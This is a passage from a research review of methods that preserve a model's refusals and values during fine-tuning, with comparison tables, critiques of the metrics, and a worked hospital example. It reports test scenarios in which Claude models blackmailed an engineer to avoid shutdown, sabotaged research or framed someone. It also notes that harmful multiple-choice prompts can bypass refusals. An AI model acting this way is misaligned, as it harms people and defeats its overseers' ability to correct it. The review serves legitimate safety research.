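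Choosing examples with moderate gradients gave a lower rate for all three models than any other method except choosing those with the smallest gradients. The examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals even better, with rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered the average score on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Choosing examples with moderate gradients requires 51% more computation. Random selection also helped, probably because it meant less training, so the choice of examples accounts for only part of the benefit. For Llama, random selection achieved nearly half of the reduction that choosing moderate gradients did.

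O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for successive tasks perpendicular to each other, came second, but on Qwen 2.5 it lowered the average score on the new tasks from 59.1 to 55.7. Both O-LoRA and moderate examples improved TruthfulQA scores by two to five points over plain fine-tuning, which is some evidence that they also protect honesty.

The paper states that EWC "notably worsens safety" on Llama, but the figures it cites show a small improvement, from 44.2% without EWC to 40.2% with it. On a second set of harmful requests, EWC did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, at 31.0% compared with 27.8%.

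### The same methods in other comparisons

O-LoRA did much worse when Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared methods in *SafeAnchor*. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and combined refusals, truthfulness and lack of social bias into a safety score out of 100.

| Method | Safety score | New tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
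| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

SafeAnchor blocks updates in the directions that matter most for 500 public safety examples, applies a KL penalty to those examples, and trains on them again if refusals drop too far. The results suggest these parts work well together, and the pattern was similar for Mistral.

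Plain LoRA cut the model's safety score by more than half but its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by only 1.3 points, so a company that tested only general knowledge would have missed the drop in safety.

The safety scores are puzzling. The composite is a simple average of three parts, so even with perfect scores on the other two, the original model would need at least 74.2 on TruthfulQA to reach 91.4. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 48 in the experiments on Subspace Tuning and self-distillation. The test may have used a different scoring method, but the composite is still hard to compare with any other result.

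Safe LoRA, which projects an adapter's update onto the difference between the base and chat models, appears in several comparisons with conflicting results:

- In the maths experiment with 10% harmful data, it lowered the rate of harmful responses from 76.7% to 24.4%. On film reviews with the same share of harmful data, it only lowered it from 78.3% to 72.4%.
- Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that it lowered Llama 3's rate from 38.3% to 20.3% after three tasks but slightly raised Mistral's, from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate run on Mistral, applying the projection to every layer lowered the rate from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original 52.1%.
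- In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate after maths training from 6.9% to 3.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. After training on science reasoning, Qwen3 8B's rate was higher with Safe LoRA (9.7%) than without it (5.7%), and its accuracy was lower.

Safe LoRA raised Llama 3's over-refusal rate from 11.1% to 43.7%, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado treat as a drawback. The original model refused 72.4% of the same requests, so Safe LoRA was also partly restoring old behaviour, though that behaviour was undesirable.

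Direct comparisons remain uncommon. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) tests preference training, safety replay and merging on models with one to two billion weights. It reports that no earlier study had compared all three on models of this size across several fields.

### The methods in one table

Scores from different papers can't be combined into a ranking. Plain adapters trained on the same maths dataset gave harmful-response rates of 66.0% and 6.9% in two of these papers, a larger gap than most defences produce. Llama 3's harmful-response rate after the same three tasks also ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on the order of the tasks.

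Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that papers also differ in the layers trained, the length of training, the harmful requests used and the model that judges the answers. In their own tests, one judge checked for harm and another for compliance, and their results sometimes showed opposite trends for the same model.

The table therefore compares each method's results only with others from the same experiment. "No test" means that none of the experiments discussed so far measured that outcome. For safety, that outcome is refusals or emergent misalignment.

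| Method | Data used for protection | Extra memory and compute | Evidence on safety | Evidence on prior capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing selected weights | A few prompts, harmful ones if the aim is to protect refusals | One search before training | Most refusals survived with 5% harmful data but not with 15% (Lee and colleagues) | Worst old score 0.502, or 0.263 with nothing frozen (Aguilar) |
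| Low-rank adapters | None | Less than full fine-tuning | Protected Llama on harmless data, barely protected Qwen (*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*) | Usually less forgetting than full fine-tuning (Biderman and colleagues) |
| Safe LoRA | None, but needs base and chat weights | One projection after training | Ranges from a large benefit to a small loss | MMLU about the same as with plain adapters (Guo, Wu and Yiu) |
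| Subspace Tuning | None | About the memory of full fine-tuning | No test | 79.6, or 37.6 with SFT (Chavan and colleagues) |
| Examples with moderate gradients | New data | 51% more compute | 10.2% harmful on Qwen 2.5, or 36.7% without (Bach and colleagues) | Little change on common-sense tests (same paper) |
| EWC | Inputs for Fisher information | Old weights and one Fisher value per trained weight | 44.8% harmful after maths, or 66.0% without (Alssum and colleagues) | 64.9 with public data, or 60.9 without EWC (Sliwa and colleagues) |
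| KL penalty on new data | New data | A second pass through the network; a second model in full fine-tuning | Little effect on refusals (Bach and colleagues), large effect on emergent misalignment (Kaczér and colleagues) | Strong protection (Riemer and colleagues) or none (Chavan and colleagues) |
| Self-distillation | New data | About 2.5 times the compute of SFT | No test | Small losses (Shenfeld and colleagues) or large ones (Chavan and colleagues) |
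| DER | Public or original safety examples | Saved scores and 5% to 10% more examples | Close to the original model (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado) | No test |
| Synthetic replay | Prompts and answers written by the model | Time to generate the data, plus longer training | 5.9% harmful with the model's own answers, 0.6% with revised ones, 6.3% without replay (Fang and colleagues) | 28.2, or 23.6 with SFT (Bansal and Sanghavi) |
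| Persona vectors | Prompts that bring out a trait | Under one GPU-hour | 0.8% misaligned, or 18.8% without (Kaczér and colleagues) | No test |
| Merging afterwards | Test examples from the new task | Almost none | 4.1% harmful after medical training, or 38.9% without (Farn and colleagues) | Restored maths but undid most of a gain on MMLU (*Spectral Unforgetting*) |
| Distillation afterwards | Public prompts | A second training stage | No test | Recovered much of the loss in most cases, none in one (Chavan and colleagues) |

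Some of the strongest methods have empty cells. Subspace Tuning has some of the best results on prior capability, but nobody in these experiments sent harmful requests to a model trained with it. The experiments also lack this test for self-distillation and distillation afterwards.

Both teams that tested DER measured refusals and performance on the fine-tuning tasks, but not whether the model kept its existing skills. DER penalises changes from the old model's answers on safety prompts, which doesn't directly protect coding ability or general knowledge. The persona-vector experiments also measured how well models learned new tasks, but didn't test older skills.

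## Do the tests show that values were kept, or only refusals?

The experiments that compare protective methods mostly measure how often a model answers plainly harmful requests. Preserving a model's values also means preserving its honesty, its character, its good judgement in unfamiliar cases and its good behaviour when it can act through software tools. A few experiments used TruthfulQA to test honesty, but none gave a fine-tuned model tools and an opportunity to misuse them.

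### What refusals reveal about other behaviour

A good score on one safety test is weak evidence of a good score on another. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on tests of deception, factuality, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other behaviour. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both tests rank the models identically. This is higher than chance alone would produce, so the tests have something in common. But the comparison was between different models, and fine-tuning a single model might still lower its scores together.

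Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models behaved differently as agents than in chat. In fictional scenarios where they acted as agents, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted mostly of chat conversations without tools. That training had been enough when people used the models mainly for chat. A hospital that lets its model send emails or order tests therefore can't assume from the model's refusals in chat that it will use those tools safely.

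Some tests of behaviour other than refusal are already public. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mentions MASK, a test of deception, and uses Petri, which audits a model's behaviour over several turns of conversation. A fine-tuner could run both tests on the reference model and the new model and compare the results without the original data.

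### How much does the refusal count vary?

The harmful-response rate can be unsteady even as a measure of refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

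Results also varied when the team tested the same model repeatedly, and generally varied more after fine-tuning. When a user asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned model rebuked the user in one answer and wrote xenophobic remarks in another. Rates close to zero leave less room for variation, but many comparisons of protective methods use a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

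An overall rate can also hide a serious failure in one category. SORRY-Bench, the test Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. If a model went from refusing all ten requests in one category to answering all ten, its overall rate would rise by 10/440, or 2.3 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the difference between the two seeds.

Also, a response that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. One user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law who had voted for the other party. The fine-tuned Llama model replied with a harmless remark about the economy, while the fine-tuned Mistral model wrote a list of crude insults. The judge counted both as compliance. A separate classifier, which estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, gave them 0.04 and 0.90. But toxicity scores can't replace the refusal count, because the rebuke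 about Asian students scored 0.55, nearly as high as the xenophobic answer at 0.65.

The two judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, SORRY-Bench's for compliance and Llama Guard for harm, also gave different results. On models trained on Alpaca, the compliance rate was generally higher than the harm rate, so some answers were safe without being refusals. For Llama 3.2 1B, the harm rate fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance rose overall. Two research teams using different judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether further training had made the same model safer.

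Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking that a model's answers are coherent before trusting its safety score. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the new task. For a model that now answers multiple-choice questions, this would mean asking harmful multiple-choice questions, which other researchers have found can get past refusals.

### Opinions on contested questions

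Fine-tuning can also change a model's opinions, which a refusal test doesn't measure. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked this with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The drift for each stance is

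drift = average probability after training − average probability before training

The team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed neutrality but raised support by 15 points. These shifts resembled the leanings of the datasets, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

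Scores on general skills did not fall, so those tests would have missed the change. A test of harmful requests would probably have missed it too, because an opinion about immigration isn't usually unsafe. The experiment shows that ordinary instruction data can give a model opinions, but these base models had no earlier alignment training. If a finished chat model were trained on the same data, its existing opinions might change less.

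Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on preferences between pairs of answers. They concluded that this rarely changes the values set by SFT, but their figures are less clear-cut. With an ordinary preference dataset and SimPO, a method that uses no reference model, support rose by 18 points on immigration and 27 points on climate change. Both changes are larger than the 15 points from Alpaca.

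A more controlled test used preference pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changed support for immigration by at most 2 points in either direction. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised it by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. A weaker KL penalty allowed more drift, which suggests that KL anchoring can preserve opinions as well as refusals. But the training prompts covered the same topics as the test, so this doesn't show that a KL penalty applied to prompts about recipes would preserve a model's views on immigration.

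Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT, with little contribution from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team doesn't claim this is true of other models, but if it holds more widely, most fine-tuners are using the same kind of training that set the values they want to keep.

### Does alignment carry over to new situations?

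After the blackmail results, Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would improve an agent's behaviour in situations it had not seen. They tried several kinds of extra SFT on Claude Sonnet 4, then tested whether the trained models would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant resists temptation | 15% |
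| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice conversations worked at least as well as scenarios built to resemble the test, even though the conversations involved no tools and the dilemma was the user's. They used about 3 million tokens, compared with about 30 million for the scenarios. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

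Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score more than it improved behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. A fine-tuner who replays public harmful requests and then tests the model on similar ones could likewise overestimate how well it behaves elsewhere.

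Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvements survived later training. They gave further reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first trained on documents about the constitution. The versions with the additional alignment training kept their advantage. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a much easier test than fine-tuning on clinical notes, which may contain nothing about ethics.

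In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies often give an assistant their own product name, so it makes sense for them to test the model with the name and instructions it will have in use.

Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training at Anthropic often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment is compatible with this, as it found one kind of training that carried over after others had largely failed. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch from their outputs.

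Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had the original data for their own models. Their experiments mostly test how to give a model good values, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether someone without that data can preserve a model's values.

### Which behaviour should stay the same?

Better tests would still leave a fine-tuner to decide which changes count as damage. One argument holds that this is impossible to settle without the original data:

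1. Fine-tuning should change the model's behaviour on some inputs and leave it the same on others.
2. Any method that protects the old behaviour has to distinguish between these inputs.
3. The old weights determine how the model used to respond to every input, but they don't identify which responses to keep.
4. The original data did identify them, because the developer chose its prompts to cover the behaviour that mattered.
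5. Without that data, the fine-tuner therefore lacks information that no method can recover from the weights.

The first and third premises are hard to dispute. The second is true even of methods that use no examples, though they make the distinction indirectly. KL anchoring protects behaviour on the prompts the fine-tuner supplies, and Subspace Tuning protects whatever depends on the largest singular directions.

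The fourth premise is the weakest. The data can show which subjects the developer considered important, but the developer didn't know what a particular hospital would later want to change. The examples also don't fully determine a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes two models that adopted different values after identical alignment fine-tuning, because they had previously trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave. Google DeepMind reports that removing SFT examples with an undesirable trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. A developer that has the data may therefore still not know which parts of it produced a given value.

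The fine-tuner has to decide what should change and what shouldn't, with or without the original data. The data would still help as a list of subjects to consider, so a fine-tuner who lacks it is more likely to overlook one.

### Drug questions and self-harm

Suppose a hospital wants a chat model to give its clinicians exact drug doses, where the original model usually told them to ask a pharmacist. The hospital also wants the model to keep offering support to people at risk of self-harm and withholding details that could help them hurt themselves. Some questions involve both aims, since a question about an overdose may come from a doctor treating a patient or from someone considering taking one.

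A simple model shows how fine-tuning could go wrong. Suppose the log-odds of giving a figure are the sum of two terms, one for the drug question and one for signs that the user is in distress:

log-odds = drug term + distress term

The distress term is −2.5 when there are signs of distress and zero otherwise. Fine-tuning on clinicians' questions raises the drug term from −1.4 to 2.9 and does not change the distress term. The table gives the probability that the model answers with a number.

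| Question | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drug question | 20% | 95% |
| The same question with signs of distress | 2% | 60% |

The distress term is unchanged, but it no longer outweighs the drug term. To keep the second probability at 2%, the distress term would have to change from −2.5 to about −6.8. Preserving the behaviour would therefore require changing part of the model that produced it. In a real model, distress may override the rest of the question, which would make the damage smaller, but the hospital couldn't assume this without testing it.

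The usual protections could easily miss the problem. A KL penalty on the clinicians' questions would resist the change the hospital wants, and those questions would contain no examples of distress. Anchoring on public self-harm requests would help more if some of them combined a drug question with signs of distress. But if the set also contained toxicology questions that don't indicate who is asking, the penalty would push the model back towards withholding answers from doctors.

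### Could broad anchoring be enough?

One reply is that values generalize. A model that learns to be careful and honest in a few settings may also be careful and honest in many others, so a fine-tuner who anchors it on a broad mix of prompts needn't anticipate every case.

Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They gave two models the same reinforcement learning for 95% of the training. For the remaining 5%, one model continued with standard data, while the other was trained on health conversations and rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and caution. The second model did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of exploiting flaws in how a coding task is scored. Training on the same traits without any health or science conversations also improved results on 10 health tests.

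Models trained on these traits also lost less of their alignment when the team later fine-tuned them on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. This suggests that the choice of starting model may matter as well as the method of protection. The team say they need further work to isolate the cause.

Anchoring may not generalise as well as this training did. OpenAI rewarded good behaviour in difficult situations, using detailed criteria for each one, while anchoring only trains the new model to match the old one on the chosen prompts. In the Anthropic experiments, examples of good behaviour had little effect until the answers included reasons. Many saved refusals are a single sentence with no reason. A fine-tuner might benefit more from replaying answers in which the old model explains its decision, but none of these experiments tested that for preserving values.

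For the hospital, broad anchoring would probably protect how the model responds to conversations about loneliness or exam stress, which the new data barely affects. It is less likely to protect how the model answers drug questions from people in distress, because the model has learned to give figures to clinicians and may generalize that habit to everyone else.

The hospital could address this by writing pairs of questions that differ only in whether the user shows signs of distress. The training target would be the old model's answer for the distressed user, once a clinician had checked it, and the new, more exact answer for the other user. The hospital's staff can write these pairs without the original data, and they probably know more about such cases than the model's developer did. They should also keep some pairs out of training for testing, since a benchmark like SORRY-Bench has only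 ten requests in each category.
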